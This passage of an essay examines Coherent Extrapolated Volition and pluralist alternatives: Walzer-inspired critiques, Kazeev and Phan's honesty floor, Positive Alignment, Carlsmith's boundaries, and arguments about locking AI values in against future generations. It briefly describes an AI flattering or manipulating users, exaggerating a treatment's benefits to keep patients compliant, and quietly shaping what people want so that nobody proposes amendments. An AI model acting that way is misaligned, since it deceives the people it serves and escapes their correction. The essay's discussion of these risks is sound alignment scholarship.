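Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, make the fullest criticism of CEV on these grounds in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024). They object to the idea that all of humanity shares a hidden goal that an AI could help find. They think this idea treats moral disagreement as a result of misunderstanding, too little time to think, or impulses that people's better selves would reject.

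They take their alternative from the political theorist Michael Walzer, who distinguishes a "thin" morality, which philosophers try to state without reference to any culture, from the "thick" morality that people actually live by, with all its local and accidental detail. On Walzer's view, people learn a thick morality all at once rather than starting with a thin core and adding local customs. They feel a breach of the local parts as strongly as a breach of the supposedly universal parts, and can't easily tell the two apart. A morality that pleased every culture would have to be very thin, if it existed at all.

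Leibo and colleagues argue that people object even to the goal "AI should not kill everyone" when pursuing it costs money they would rather spend on caring for the sick or preventing dangerous concentrations of power. Some people who work on AI risk would offer that goal as one so minimal that nobody could object, but agreeing on an aim doesn't settle what to give up for it. An AI acting on shared wishes would have to decide that too.

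Part of their criticism is based on a misreading of Yudkowsky's al-Qaeda story. The fundamentalists and the atheist in the story agree only on a procedure. They do not discover that they share a single extrapolated volition, as the criticism assumes, and CEV does not require every disagreement to disappear.

The main dispute is over how much people would still agree on after extrapolation. If Walzer is right, a Catholic and a Confucian extrapolated by an AI might still disagree about most of what they care about, even with much more knowledge, and CEV would have little to act on. It might have a great deal to act on if he is wrong. Nobody has run an extrapolation, so both sides are guessing.

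Leibo and colleagues would stop searching for a common goal and instead ask how people who disagree can live together. They argue that societies are held together by laws, courts, legislatures and a shared sense of what is appropriate in each setting. Any decision about a shared AI system has winners and losers, so these institutions must keep the losers engaged as well as satisfy a large enough group of winners.

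For AI, representing groups separately means many systems, each adjusted by the community that uses it. A single standard for every setting would allow only what is acceptable in all of them. A comedy writer and a kindergarten need different assistants, and so do two communities with different ideas of an insult. In research cited for this view, software rated posts by drag queens as highly toxic because of words their community uses playfully.

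Letting communities build their own AIs works well for chatbots, which can exist in thousands of versions. It is harder to apply to a Friendly AI powerful enough to shape the whole future, because people can choose among AIs only while no single AI sets the terms on which the others run. Anyone who expects one system to get that far ahead still needs to know what it should do, since by then it would be too late for communities to build their own.

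### Three kinds of pluralism

Pluralistic alignment means designing AI to reflect several differing sets of values instead of one average. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) distinguishes three forms. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether adult children should take in their elderly parents.

- *Overton pluralism* means giving the range of reasonable answers together. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of opinions that a public treats as acceptable.
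- *Steerable pluralism* means answering from a particular perspective when asked to, for example as a traditional Confucian or as a Swedish social worker.
- *Distributional pluralism* means giving different answers on different occasions, in the same proportions as some population would. Leibo and colleagues think this is most useful for simulating populations in social science.

All three forms suit a system that produces words. An AI can describe five views about a river, but it must either dam the river or leave it alone, and none of the three forms determines which it should do. Other methods take account of people's differences but, like CEV, produce one result for everybody. Leibo and colleagues describe an experiment in which people played an economic game and voted on ways of sharing out the money. The researchers trained a neural network to predict the votes, then used the predictions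 to search for a more popular policy, which won a majority among new players. In a second project, a language model drafted a statement of a group's opinion, collected each member's criticisms and revised the draft.

Recent papers differ on what an AI should collect from people. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, a workshop paper by Kazeev and Phan (2026), discusses two examples from 2025. Wan and colleagues kept disagreement among the people who label training data as information, whereas older methods averaged it away as noise. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues rejected preference matching altogether and proposed that everyone affected by a system negotiate the standards it must meet. Kazeev and Phan object that a negotiation among people with destructive values may endorse those values.

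### A fixed floor with pluralism above it

Kazeev and Phan accept that there is no single "humanity" to align an AI with, but think it dangerous to conclude that AI should reflect whatever values people have. Some values, they argue, produce failed states and extreme inequality, and many people who hold them complain about the results. Their proposal works as follows:

1. The AI's objective is competence, meaning that it solves the user's actual problem. Developers test this by results chosen in advance, such as whether a business survives or a patient recovers. They don't rely on whether the user liked the answer.
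2. Factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness limit how the AI may pursue the objective. Developers can test accuracy with forecasting scores, and honesty by rewording a question to see whether the AI's stated confidence still matches its internal probabilities. Lawfulness mostly rules things out, such as fabricating evidence or helping with a bribe, even where bribes are normal.
3. The AI never trades a limit for a better result. If it can't help without crossing one, it refuses.
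4. Above this floor, values can vary. The AI adapts its language, manners and assumptions to the place, and people choose contested goals for themselves. One community may judge a school by what its pupils later earn, and another by how well they get on with their neighbours.

The limits matter most when breaking them would help. An AI that learned only from results would find that exaggerating a treatment's benefits makes patients more likely to keep taking it. Kazeev and Phan forbid this lie however much good it does, though they let the AI choose what to emphasize and when to speak, as an honest doctor would. Similarly, the AI may write a persuasive sales pitch as long as it doesn't invent a testimonial.

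Young would ask whose values this floor reflects. Accuracy is easy to defend, because whether it rains tomorrow doesn't depend on anyone's culture. It is harder to defend lawfulness, because researchers can measure how predictably officials apply rules, but those measurements don't show that predictable rules matter more than a duty to find one's nephew a job. Kazeev and Phan support ranking predictable rules higher with evidence that the rule of law predicts prosperity, though that evidence will mainly persuade people who already rank prosperity highly.

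They also say that the floor expresses what people want from an AI when they reflect, rather than what they reward in the moment. This applies Yudkowsky's distinction between Fred's volition and his decision to a few general requirements. It suggests that pluralists who want any limits may need a little extrapolation, and that their disagreement with CEV is about how far to take it.

### Flourishing on the user's own terms

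Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) argue in *Positive Alignment* that AI should do more than avoid harm. They compare current safety work to the period when psychologists studied little besides mental illness. They picture an AI's possible behaviour as a landscape with basins where it tends to settle. Safety training pushes the AI away from the bad basins, such as manipulation and flattery, but leaves it on a wide plain where it is merely "not-unsafe". Positive alignment would add good basins, and there would be several because a good life differs between people and places.

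Laukkonen and colleagues favour consented guidance, in which users or communities decide what they want help with and the AI helps them act on those longer-term aims day to day, provided it always stays safe and cooperative. They contrast this with an arrangement in which experts define people's goals for them. Under consented guidance, a man who wants to drink less could authorise the AI to argue with him on a Friday night, while another user may prefer a system that simply follows instructions. Laukkonen and colleagues also want many legitimate centres of oversight, so that no single institution decides what a good life is.

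Unlike CEV, this proposal can work even if people's values never converge. It also stays close to what a person would accept now, since the man who wants to drink less can withdraw his permission on Saturday.

The drawback of representing groups separately is that it gives less guidance about conflicts between them. Two communities may each have a clear idea of flourishing and need the same valley for it, and asking each what it wants doesn't settle how to divide the valley.

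### Boundaries between people who disagree

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes up that problem in his essay "Being nicer than Clippy". He asks what is wrong with Clippy, the imaginary paperclip-making AI, apart from its taste for paperclips. He imagines a sect of kind, law-abiding humans who spend their own money making paperclips and stack the boxes in their garages. A liberal society has no more reason to interfere with them than with stamp collectors or Mormons. Carlsmith calls wishes about what other people do in the space that is properly theirs "meddling preferences".

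He then lets the sect grow, entirely by fair means, until it controls most of the resources of the future. Everyone else keeps a safe and very large space, but most of the galaxies become paperclips. Carlsmith would consider this a catastrophic waste, but very different from killing people and taking their property, because the sect has attacked nobody and has won a competition for unclaimed resources. He argues that the more differences in values a society accepts as grounds for force, the more violence or uniformity it will get.

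An AI built on this view would guard the boundaries between people and do little to improve what happens within those boundaries. It would need less agreement than an AI that had to find the best use of everything. But Yudkowsky's objection to separate individual wishes also applies here, because somebody has to set the boundaries in advance. Carlsmith admits that people disagree about when something becomes someone's property, and about whether a government may tax rich paperclip-makers to help poor staple-makers. He does not claim that his liberalism is neutral or that every kind of agent would eventually accept it.

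Carlsmith also thinks that if AIs that matter morally already exist when a builder chooses an extrapolation base, the builder should plausibly include them, even if their values are unlike ours. A policy of excluding those who would make the future worse by our standards could exclude many humans too.

### Who speaks for a group

Representing a culture separately requires someone or something to state what the culture wants. Existing leaders are the easiest people to ask, but they have a stake in the answer. The same problem arises when a community trains its own chatbot, because some members have to choose the training examples.

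An AI that could model individuals well could work out a group's view from its members, so it would not need a spokesman for the group. It would still need to know who the members are. For Young, membership depends on whether a person feels an affinity with the group, whether other members accept him, and whether outsiders treat him as one of them. These criteria can conflict. A convert may feel Jewish while a rabbi disagrees that he is, and employers may still treat a man as a member of a caste he has renounced.

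Critics have also objected that group representation divides a society into selfish interest groups. *Social Difference as a Political Resource*, a later piece by Young, replies that including different groups adds to what everyone knows and makes decisions more likely to take account of everyone's interests. For example, someone who uses a wheelchair knows things about a city that its planners may have missed. This is a good reason to listen to a group, but a weaker reason to give it its own vote in CEV, where the AI would already be modelling each of the group's members in detail.

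Young proposed special representation only for oppressed groups, so an AI that gave every culture an equal voice would not be following her proposal. To follow it, the AI would have to decide which groups are oppressed.

### Dissenters inside a group

The Santa Clara Pueblo, a Native American tribe in New Mexico, granted membership to the children of men who married outside the tribe but not to the children of women who did. Julia Martinez, a member whose children were excluded, sued. In *Santa Clara Pueblo v. Martinez* (1978), the US Supreme Court held that federal law gave her no right to bring the case in federal court. The decision protected the tribe's power to govern itself and left Martinez with no remedy outside the tribe.

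For such cases, Kymlicka distinguished between protecting a group from the larger society's decisions, as when outsiders could buy up all its land, and letting the group restrict its own members in the name of tradition. He supported the protection and generally opposed the restrictions. Young wanted one system of rights for everyone and another specific to groups, and said that nobody may use a group's rights to take away a member's general rights. Carlsmith makes an exception to his boundaries for abuse inside them, because a parent who tortures a child at home is violating the child's boundary.

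Leibo and colleagues also see this danger, pointing out that people once considered slavery appropriate and that current norms of helpfulness leave women with more of the unrewarded work. They think a society can fairly easily tolerate one odd individual, but that it is much harder to get large groups to tolerate a small group they find unacceptable. Their main remedy is healthy institutions for resolving conflict, but these help a dissenter only if she can reach an institution that her own group doesn't control.

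The 2026 proposals only partly resolve conflicts between groups and their dissenting members. Requiring an AI to act lawfully gives dissenters little protection when the law favors the group, although Kazeev and Phan don't require an AI to carry out every lawful request and treat unjust laws as a separate problem. Laukkonen and colleagues want both individual users and communities to keep control of their own aims. Those aims can conflict, for example when a daughter wants help leaving a religious community and its elders want an AI that will talk her out of it.

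Protecting dissenters therefore requires some rules that bind every group, and Young, Kymlicka and Carlsmith all accept such rules in some form. Somebody has to choose these rules for everyone, so a builder who represents cultures separately still faces CEV's problem, but only for the rights that no culture may override.

### People with several groups, and groups that change

Most people belong to more than one group. Young noted that gay men may be Black, rich, homeless or old, and that these differences can divide them and give them allies among straight men. *Citizenship and Difference* (1998) finds the same false universalism in the category "woman" as in older ideas of the citizen, and proposes a "differentiated universalism" that still aims to include everyone but makes room for difference. An AI that assigned each person to a single group would repeat the mistake within each group.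 An AI that gave votes to every group would have to decide how to count someone who belongs to six of them, and how it drew the group boundaries could change the result.

Overlapping membership may also make separate representation less necessary. Leibo and colleagues take from Walzer the hypothesis that societies have less conflict when their members have more complex identities. Two people who disagree about religion may find that they support the same trade union. If the hypothesis is right, a builder should make it easy to join and start groups, and should avoid schemes that reward people for staying in only one.

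Young thought of groups as changeable, and of group difference as a relation that matters in some settings and not in others. People who use wheelchairs, for example, differ from others in athletics or health care but not in many other respects. Groups also remake themselves, as Black Americans and American Indians did when they built new political movements partly out of older traditions. In her later work, Young put more weight on people's positions in social structures than on their identities.

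A list of groups inside an AI would not change in this way unless somebody designed it to. A builder in 1950 who gave each recognised culture a voice would probably have left out gay people, whom few governments then regarded as a group with views of its own. Leibo and colleagues want communities to teach their AIs through continual feedback, and Laukkonen and colleagues include continual adaptation among their design principles. Both ideas would let a listed group's norms change. But a new group also needs a way onto the list, and the groups already on it have a reason to keep it off, since each newcomer would reduce their share.

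## The argument that favouring a group imposes present values on future generations

People not yet born are worse placed than any new group, because they cannot even ask for a place on the list. The main moral argument against favouritism concerns them, and it runs as follows:

1. A group's values belong to its time, and later people would reject some of them.
2. A powerful enough AI can make the values it starts with permanent.
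3. Later people cannot consent to those values beforehand or undo them afterwards.
4. Settling which values will govern other people's lives, without their say and beyond their power to undo, wrongs them.
5. So a builder who favours a group in such an AI wrongs the people who come later.

This argument is a reconstruction, since early writers on Friendly AI made its points in different places. Yudkowsky's 2003 remark about stamping one civilisation on the next billion years comes closest to the whole argument. In the 2004 paper, he wondered whether people today would look like barbarians a few years later, and noted that many people could still remember when black passengers had to ride at the back of the bus. He also objected to separate individual wishes because the programmers' mistakes would be "enshrined forever". The claims about consent and wrongdoing are much older than AI.

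The conclusion applies only to favouritism that lasts. A government that protects its farmers with a tariff favours a group, but the next government can abolish the tariff. An AI's builder could likewise give a group a temporary advantage that later people were free to remove.

### Governing beyond the grave

In 1790 the politician Edmund Burke defended the English constitution partly by citing Parliament's promise, made after the revolution of 1688, to submit itself and its posterity "for ever" to the new monarchs. Thomas Paine replied in *Rights of Man* (1791) that no parliament could have the power to bind its posterity. He argued that every generation must be as free to act for itself as the generations before it, and called "governing beyond the grave" the most insolent of all tyrannies.

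Paine then had to explain why anyone should obey an old law. He answered that the living could repeal it, and that they consented to it by leaving it in place.

In a letter to James Madison in September 1789, Thomas Jefferson proposed a stricter rule, that every constitution and law should expire after 19 years. He wrote that the earth belongs to the living "in usufruct", meaning that they may use it but not ruin it for those who follow. He calculated from mortality tables that half the adults alive at any moment would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded to 19 years. He thought a power of repeal was not enough, because factions could capture the legislature and stop the majority from using it.

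Madison replied that the dead leave improvements as well as burdens, so the living may owe something in return. He also feared that a government with an expiry date would lose people's respect and leave a dangerous period without a government when it ended.

Paine's account of consent depends on the power to repeal. If later people could not change an AI's values, the fact that they had not changed them would not show whether they approved. Jefferson's worry applies to a subtler case, in which the AI formally allows amendments but shapes what people want, so nobody ever proposes one.

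### Lewis's conditioners

In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), C. S. Lewis argued that each new power over nature is also a power of some people over others, and of earlier generations over later ones. He imagined one generation eventually mastering human nature and gaining the power to choose what all later generations would value. Lewis called the few hundred people who make this choice the "conditioners", and argued that they would also determine how later people used the wonderful machines they inherited.

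Carlsmith, in *On the abolition of man*, sees a resemblance between the conditioners and the programmers of CEV. He notes that even a worldwide democratic process within one generation would involve very few people compared with everyone who might live under the result.

Lewis accepted that parents and teachers have always tried to shape the young. He thought the conditioners would differ partly because they would have far more power, but mainly because they would no longer feel bound by the morality they hand on. He compared two Roman fathers who teach their sons that it is noble to die for one's country. The father who believes this is like an old bird teaching a young bird to fly, while the one who only finds the belief useful is more like a poultry-keeper, who raises birds for purposes they know nothing about.

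This objection is about the teacher's beliefs, so it could excuse a sincere builder who locked in his group's values because he thought they were objectively true. Lewis might have answered that the morality he meant was common to all cultures, so no single group could claim it. But a builder who wants to favour his own group will often believe that its values are true. Carlsmith argues that sincerity isn't enough, because even if some values were objectively correct, it would not follow that anyone may force them into other people's brains, just as a Christian doesn't have to support an inquisition.

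### The Greeks and the Americans of 1800

Writing on Friendly AI usually uses ancient Greece as its example of a builder with outdated values. Arbital asks what the Greeks could have done to avoid warping the future beyond repair if they had invented superintelligence. In Arbital's example, an AI programmed with the Greeks' own values would have promoted glorious deaths in battle. This is a caricature of Greek ethics, but the example requires only one value that later people would reject.

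The Greeks could instead have let the AI's values change, but random changes are not improvements. They could have told it to predict what people would think in a thousand years and act on that. But the AI's own actions would affect what those people thought, and without its help they might have wrecked their minds trying to make themselves happier. Arbital suggests that the Greeks should have specified which kinds of change count as progress, such as learning new facts or considering more arguments, but not where those changes lead.

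That amounts to CEV with the Greeks in the extrapolation base. They could still spoil it by checking the result and cancelling it because it contained no glorious deaths. If they honourably refused to check, they might discover too late that an error in the code was turning their world into paperclips.

Yudkowsky raised this difficulty in 2004 when he asked, "should the past have a veto over the future?" He was considering a "Last Judge", a tolerant and broad-minded person who would look at the extrapolated outcome and answer only yes or no. To show how hard this job would be, he imagined the Americans of 1800 judging the America of 2000. Some would be horrified that federal law had overruled white voters in each state on whether black people counted as people. Abolitionists would be glad that slavery had ended, but most would recoil from interracial marriage and might wonder whether abolition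 had been a good idea if it led to that.

Yudkowsky thought that the future, however good, was certain to horrify people today in some way. He still didn't want to run an AI blindly, and he left open whether it would need a Last Judge.

The example shows that horror at a future is weak evidence against it. Horror is still some evidence, since the Greeks would also be horrified by the paperclips, and rightly so. Yudkowsky's readers naturally side with the later society in his example because they belong to it. In another essay, Carlsmith points out that nearly everyone is glad that the process that created them did not create someone with different values. If people today accidentally filled the future with beings who wanted to maximise suffering, those beings would be grateful that nobody had interfered.

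Carlsmith proposes asking whether the earlier people would approve if they reflected. If someone could have convinced Aristotle, who defended slavery, that no human being is by nature another's property, then preventing later people from abolishing slavery would have been a mistake by Aristotle's own standards.

By the same test, the imposition argument is weaker against a selective CEV than against programming a group's values in directly. An AI that extrapolated Phlebas's Nobel laureates would act on what they would think after learning more, and later people might agree with much of that. If reflection removes most of what is peculiar to a culture, the AI would produce much the same future from ancient Greeks as from modern Swedes, and the builder's choice of group would hardly matter. If much of the culture survives reflection, the future produced from the Greeks would still reflect distinctively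 Greek values.

Some values also last much longer than the groups that hold them. Lewis filled an appendix with moral sayings from many cultures and periods to illustrate how much they have in common. The argument is consistent with this, because it requires only that some of a group's values become outdated. An AI that made the group's whole outlook permanent would make those outdated values permanent too.

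### How long an AI could keep its values

Past rulers who wanted to fix their values permanently had to rely on successors, who died or changed their minds. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and lock-in* that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities like a human's, could remove this obstacle. AGI would make it technically possible to preserve detailed specifications of many different values perfectly, far into the future. Institutions run by AGI could then pursue those values competently for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

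Their case for this stability is that an institution stores the values digitally, uses error correction to repair any damage, and keeps copies in different places so that a local disaster cannot destroy them all.

Copying helps so much because an institution can use intact copies to repair corrupted ones. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of corruption in a year. If an institution compares three copies every year and repairs any that differs from the other two, it can lose the original only if at least two copies fail in the same year, which has a probability of about 0.03%. With five copies, at least three have to fail, and the probability falls to about 0.001%. These figures assume that copies fail independently, so they don't account for a war that destroys every copy or a rebel who rewrites them all. Finnveden and colleagues accept that a worldwide catastrophe or intelligent action could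 interrupt an otherwise stable institution.

This argument relies on known engineering, and nobody has tested it over long periods. Preserving a text is also easier than preserving its meaning. Americans still have the exact words of their 1787 constitution but disagree about what those words require. An institution might avoid this problem by storing whole AIs and restarting an original one whenever a dispute arose.

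The AIs that run the institution must also keep their goals. That would be fairly simple if each AI stored its goals in a separate file that learning never altered. It is harder if the goals are spread through the same network as everything else the AI has learned, because learning something new might change them.

Holden Karnofsky has argued that this could be the most important century in history. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, he named lock-in as one of the weakest parts of his case. He called his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy" and said that no in-depth technical report supported it. He still thought that a society could remain stable for billions of years if enough of it were digital, since it could use backup copies to reverse any change. He suggested that a government with much more control over the world, and less left to improve, might decide to keep things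 as they were.

Yudkowsky expected an AI's goals to become permanent even if nobody planned it. According to *What I Think, If Not Why*, a carelessly built AI would improve itself haphazardly and might change its goals by accident. Once it was clever enough to guarantee that further improvements would not change its goals, they would stay fixed forever.

A powerful AI could make values permanent, but it need not, because its builder has some choice about what to fix. Under CEV, for example, humanity's extrapolated volition could replace the procedure the AI started with.

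People's beliefs might also get stuck gradually, without any all-powerful AI. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) describe a loop in which language models learn people's beliefs, repeat them to users, and then learn again from what those users believe. They modelled the loop mathematically, simulated it with language models, and analysed records of real conversations with GPT models. In those conversations, diversity dropped suddenly after the release of new GPT versions and stayed lower.

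The drop fits the hypothesis, but a new release can also change who uses a chatbot and what they use it for. Less varied conversations are very different from values that nobody can ever change. The study gives some reason to watch for a gradual narrowing of opinion, but little evidence about how long an AI government could last.

### Permanence, intent and consent

Every generation shapes the next, usually without causing outrage, so people who make the imposition argument have to explain why locking values into an AI is worse than raising a child or writing a constitution.

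| Case | Is it deliberate? | Do later people agree to it first? | Can they undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parents raise a child in their religion | Yes | No | Usually |
| A country adopts a constitution that later voters can amend | Yes | No | Yes, with effort |
| A language dies because parents stop teaching it | Often not | No | Rarely |
| A builder locks a group's values into an AI | Yes | No | No |

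Later people don't consent beforehand in any of these cases, so lack of consent cannot be the whole difference. Carlsmith imagines a parent who wonders whether to teach a small child to share, because the child might really be a follower of Ayn Rand, the novelist who praised selfishness, and might despise the lesson on reflection. But a small child may not have settled values yet. If parents had to wait for the child's considered agreement, they could not raise the child at all.

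Lewis put much of the blame on deliberate control, and thought people would be less free if someone else had chosen their values. Carlsmith disagrees. In his example, he can create one person, who will receive a machine that can make either joy or paperclips. He creates Bob, knowing that Bob loves joy and will choose it. Bob can still think for as long as he likes, and nobody is threatening him. Similarly, if you learned that a powerful being had created you for your values, you would be just as able to quit your job as before.

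This is a good reply to the claim that deliberate creation makes people slaves, but it doesn't answer other objections to deliberate control. Carlsmith himself notes that relations such as domination and oppression need an agent on both sides. A drought can ruin a farmer's life, for example, but it can't dominate him because it isn't an agent.

The example of Bob also creates a problem for the claim that favouring a group wrongs later people. A decision that reshapes the whole future will change who is born, as the philosopher Derek Parfit pointed out about much smaller decisions. Suppose a builder's choice leads to Bob's birth instead of Alice's. Alice never exists to object, and Bob, who may be delighted with his values, cannot complain that a different choice would have been better for him, because he would not have existed.

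Carlsmith doesn't think this frees the builder from blame. He imagines a dictator who fills the future with happy copies of himself, all loyal to his regime, and thinks this could still be tyranny over the future. The imposition argument applies easily if some of the copies change their minds and find that they cannot change the government. It is harder to apply if the dictator ensures that nobody ever dissents. That future may be worse, but an objection to it would have to rest on something other than its inhabitants' complaints, such as the loss of every other way of life.

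Permanence therefore matters most where later people may disagree, as Paine's account of repeal suggests. But permanence alone isn't wrong. Doctors eradicated smallpox without asking future generations, and hardly anyone would call this an imposition, even if it were irreversible.

Yudkowsky allowed for some permanent rules. He guessed that the procedure replacing CEV's initial one would include a bill of rights, and that humanity might make it binding forever, even on people who later changed their minds. He refused to write the rights into the initial procedure himself because he expected that if he wrote down ten, he would get at least three wrong. So CEV does not rule out imposing values on later people, but it is meant to ensure that humanity, after reflection, would make that choice instead of the programmers.

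It seems wrong for a builder to settle a question for later people when they might have good reason to disagree and have no say in the matter. This doesn't apply to every question, since nobody thinks that later people need a chance to bring smallpox back. But a builder who may be mistaken about his own values will find it hard to tell which questions later people might have good reason to dispute, so he has reason to leave more of them open than he thinks necessary.

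### Whether refusing to pass on values is neutral

Yudkowsky argued in *Value Is Fragile* (2009) that it would be a disaster if a builder tried to avoid imposing values by passing on none. He thought the future would contain "almost nothing of worth" unless the AI's goals inherited human morals in detail, along with the standards by which people revise those morals. In one of his examples, an AI with every human value except boredom might find the single best experience and replay it forever.

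Yudkowsky was happy to imagine a future galaxy full of strange beings whose pleasures and life stories we could never understand. But he claimed that even this strangeness has to come from human values, including the love of novelty, because a goal chosen at random would more likely produce something dull, like a galaxy of paperclips.

Carlsmith reaches a similar conclusion without relying on the claim that value is fragile. If one group of people refuses to influence what future people value, other people or blind natural processes will shape those values instead. Other people have no special right to this influence. Natural processes don't oppress anyone, but they produced smallpox and dementia as well as humans, so he sees no reason to prefer their results by default.

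These replies show that a builder cannot avoid responsibility by passing on nothing, but they do not justify favouring a group. Yudkowsky wrote that the six billion people then alive carried the "seed complexity" of a much larger future. This is a reason to preserve what people have in common, such as the dislike of endless repetition that Swedes and Yoruba share. A future based on either people's values would probably avoid Yudkowsky's worst case, so the fragility of value gives a builder little reason to favour either group over the other or over humanity as a whole.

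Fragility could also worsen the conflict between groups. If a small error in an AI's values could ruin the future, each group may see its rivals' values as such an error. A builder who believed this would want precise control over the future, and the imposition argument is an objection to that kind of control.

### Hanson's objection to controlling descendants

Robin Hanson, an economist who debated Yudkowsky for years, doubts that anyone should have such control, even on behalf of all humanity. In the comments under *What I Think, If Not Why*, he argued that wanting an AI to follow the choices of a very abstract procedure is still wanting something for the world. He added that many people would see Yudkowsky's attempt to build such an AI as "an act of war against them", even though Yudkowsky might think they should be grateful.

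Yudkowsky replied that a person who divides a pie into three equal shares is not on the same moral level as one who takes the whole pie. He said that Hanson's reasoning would make George Washington just a tyrant who wanted democracy. Another commenter answered that Washington had used force to crush the Whiskey Rebellion, a revolt by farmers against a federal tax. Equal shares are fairer than one person taking everything, as Yudkowsky says, but someone may still have to force them on people who reject the division.

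Carlsmith reconstructs Hanson's objection to controlling later generations as an argument that starts from history. Human values have changed enormously, and Hanson thinks competition, accident and economic change caused most of this, with rational reflection playing little part. He expects this process to continue with or without AI, so people ten generations from now might have values as strange to us as those we fear in machines. He therefore sees fearing AIs more than future humans as favouritism towards our own kind. We are also glad that the ancient Greeks did not control our values, so he thinks we should be wary of controlling our descendants' values.

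Carlsmith suspects that Hanson overestimates how much the Greeks would object to modern values after reflection. He adds that if the Greeks would be horrified by us even after full reflection, we can expect to be horrified by our descendants in the same way, and Hanson needs to explain why we should accept that. Caring about the future seems to give us a reason to influence it more. But Carlsmith is uneasy about controlling what future humans value, and thinks Hanson is right to draw attention to this.

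The dispute affects how much the imposition argument has to prove. If values change mostly because people learn and think, a builder who locks in his group's present values makes Aristotle's mistake, and he has a selfish reason to leave them open to change. If values change mostly through accident and competition, he may have no such reason, since his group could be right to expect that it would hate the result. The main objection to lock-in is then that later people are entitled to govern themselves, even in ways he would never approve of.

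A builder who accepts that later generations have this right cannot protect it just by leaving his own AI's values open. If Finnveden and colleagues are right about what AGI makes possible, someone else could still lock in values permanently. To prevent that, the builder or others would need enough power to stop every such attempt for as long as the technology exists. They would also have to stop later generations from choosing to give up their freedom to change their minds, which would itself be a small but permanent imposition.

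## Whether living humans are themselves a favoured group

CEV starts from everyone alive on the day the AI begins its work, which leaves out most of the people who will have to live with the result. A critic can therefore apply the argument against favouritism to CEV itself, since the living are only one group among all the people who will ever exist.

In January 2013, a commenter in a LessWrong open thread asked why a friendly AI should extrapolate from present humans rather than future or past ones, and why from humans rather than mammals, males or the friends of Eliezer Yudkowsky. The commenter said that earlier attempts to raise the question had met with indifference or hostility.

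Even among humans, the starting date affects how much weight each group gets. By United Nations estimates, Africans were about 9% of the world's people in 1950 and are nearly 19% today. An AI that counted everyone equally would give them about twice as much weight today as it would have in 1950. In *CEV*, a utilitarian critique, Brian Tomasik mentions that Catholics are numerous partly because their church discouraged birth control.

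The question was why only the present generation's preferences should decide what the AI does. One answer is that living people care about their descendants, and many care about animals, so the AI would look after both. The questioner had already ruled this out, because it still lets the present generation's preferences decide and counts everyone else only as far as those preferences reach. People can care about others without giving them a say, as a father who loves his daughter may still choose her husband for her.

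### Seed complexity and later rethinking

Yudkowsky had given part of an answer in 2004. He credited the people then alive with the "seed complexity" of the future and thought that at least some of the key decisions were rightly theirs. He added that these decisions were "not beyond the rethinking of future generations", because the living would create, and perhaps become, the minds that did the rethinking.

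The point about seed complexity explains why an AI has to start with data from living people, since it cannot read values from brains that don't exist yet. It does not give the living a special right to decide. The population of Lagos probably carries nearly every human drive too, but Yudkowsky would not have extrapolated the values of Lagos's residents alone.

The promise of rethinking is more relevant, and CEV makes some provision for it. The AI is supposed to look ahead for moral regrets, such as a later discovery that it was a crime to keep chimpanzees in cages or send children to school. Yudkowsky wrote, "if we predictably scream later, the rules change now." He also expected a gradual move to direct voting. People's actual decisions always count for something in the extrapolation, and they would count for more as people became wise enough to choose what their volitions would have chosen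 anyway. He saw CEV as a way to give humanity time to grow up.

The "we" who scream later could be today's people grown wiser, in which case the AI is only checking the living against their own later selves. But they may instead be descendants with different values, and then the AI has to predict people whose lives and opinions it will help to shape. Direct voting would help those descendants only if the first round had left them something to vote on, and Yudkowsky allowed that the first round might bind them with a permanent bill of rights.

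### Whether every generation leads to the same place

One reply in the 2013 thread would make the choice of generation almost harmless. If the extrapolation is good enough, a participant argued, the process supplies most of the content and the group it starts from is a minor detail. A sceptic restated the claim as an equation:

CEV(ancient Greece) = CEV(today)

In other words, the ancient Greeks, properly extrapolated, would want what people alive now would want if properly extrapolated. The participant said that a defence of this would take a whole post, and did not give one. For the equation to hold, several things would have to be true of moral change:

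- *Extrapolation removes whatever separates the two periods.* The differences would have to come from factual mistakes, arguments that nobody had considered, or impulses that people would rather not have. In Sophocles' play, Antigone would sooner die than leave her brother unburied. She believes that the gods require the burial, but she might keep some of her conviction after she stopped believing in the gods.
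- *The order of the arguments doesn't matter.* Tomasik thinks it might matter a great deal. He describes human values as a thousand random shards of intuition, and expects that a procedure which happened to stress some of them could reach a drastically different result.
- *Historical accidents wash out.* CEV models people as growing up together, which might seem to carry the Greeks along the road that led to the present. Another commenter in the thread raised this idea but found it implausible, because it assumes that history could only have gone one way. Greeks who had lost to Persia might have grown up together into something else.
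- *Both sides use the same procedure.* Greek programmers would have written their own definition of a wiser person, so the two sides of the equation might not involve the same CEV at all.

Even if both populations ended up wanting the same things, the two AIs might behave differently. Under the 2004 rules, an AI gives less weight to a positive proposal the harder it would be to explain to the people whose wishes it was derived from. The Greeks would presumably start further from what both populations end up wanting, so their AI would do less to bring it about. Yudkowsky later made those rules optional, but any builder who wants the AI to respect people as they are now will need something similar.

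*Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* compares a hunter-gatherer, who wants to hunt well and become chief, with a computer scientist, who wants to know whether a large random pattern in a mathematical game could die out. Education, culture and circumstances largely determine what each finds worth doing. This is a good objection if CEV has to decide how people spend their days, but a weaker one if CEV only sets a few background rules, as Yudkowsky hoped, and leaves one person to hunt and the other to do mathematics. Treating the extrapolated wishes of living people as those of humanity is fairly plausible for basic conclusions, such as not letting everyone starve, but much less plausible for decisions about what to do with a galaxy.

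The reasoning behind the equation might also let a builder extrapolate only one nation, which is a problem for its defenders. They can partly answer this by distinguishing generations from factions. A whole generation contains gentle and cruel people in roughly the usual proportions, and human genes have changed little since ancient Greece, whereas a faction may consist of people with an unusual temperament. The equation could therefore hold for generations but not for a gang of psychopaths. Even so, a builder would have little reason to extrapolate all of today's humanity rather than only today's Brazilians.

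### People whose existence depends on the answer

If the starting point does matter, it seems fair to consult later generations as well, but the AI's decision affects who they will be.

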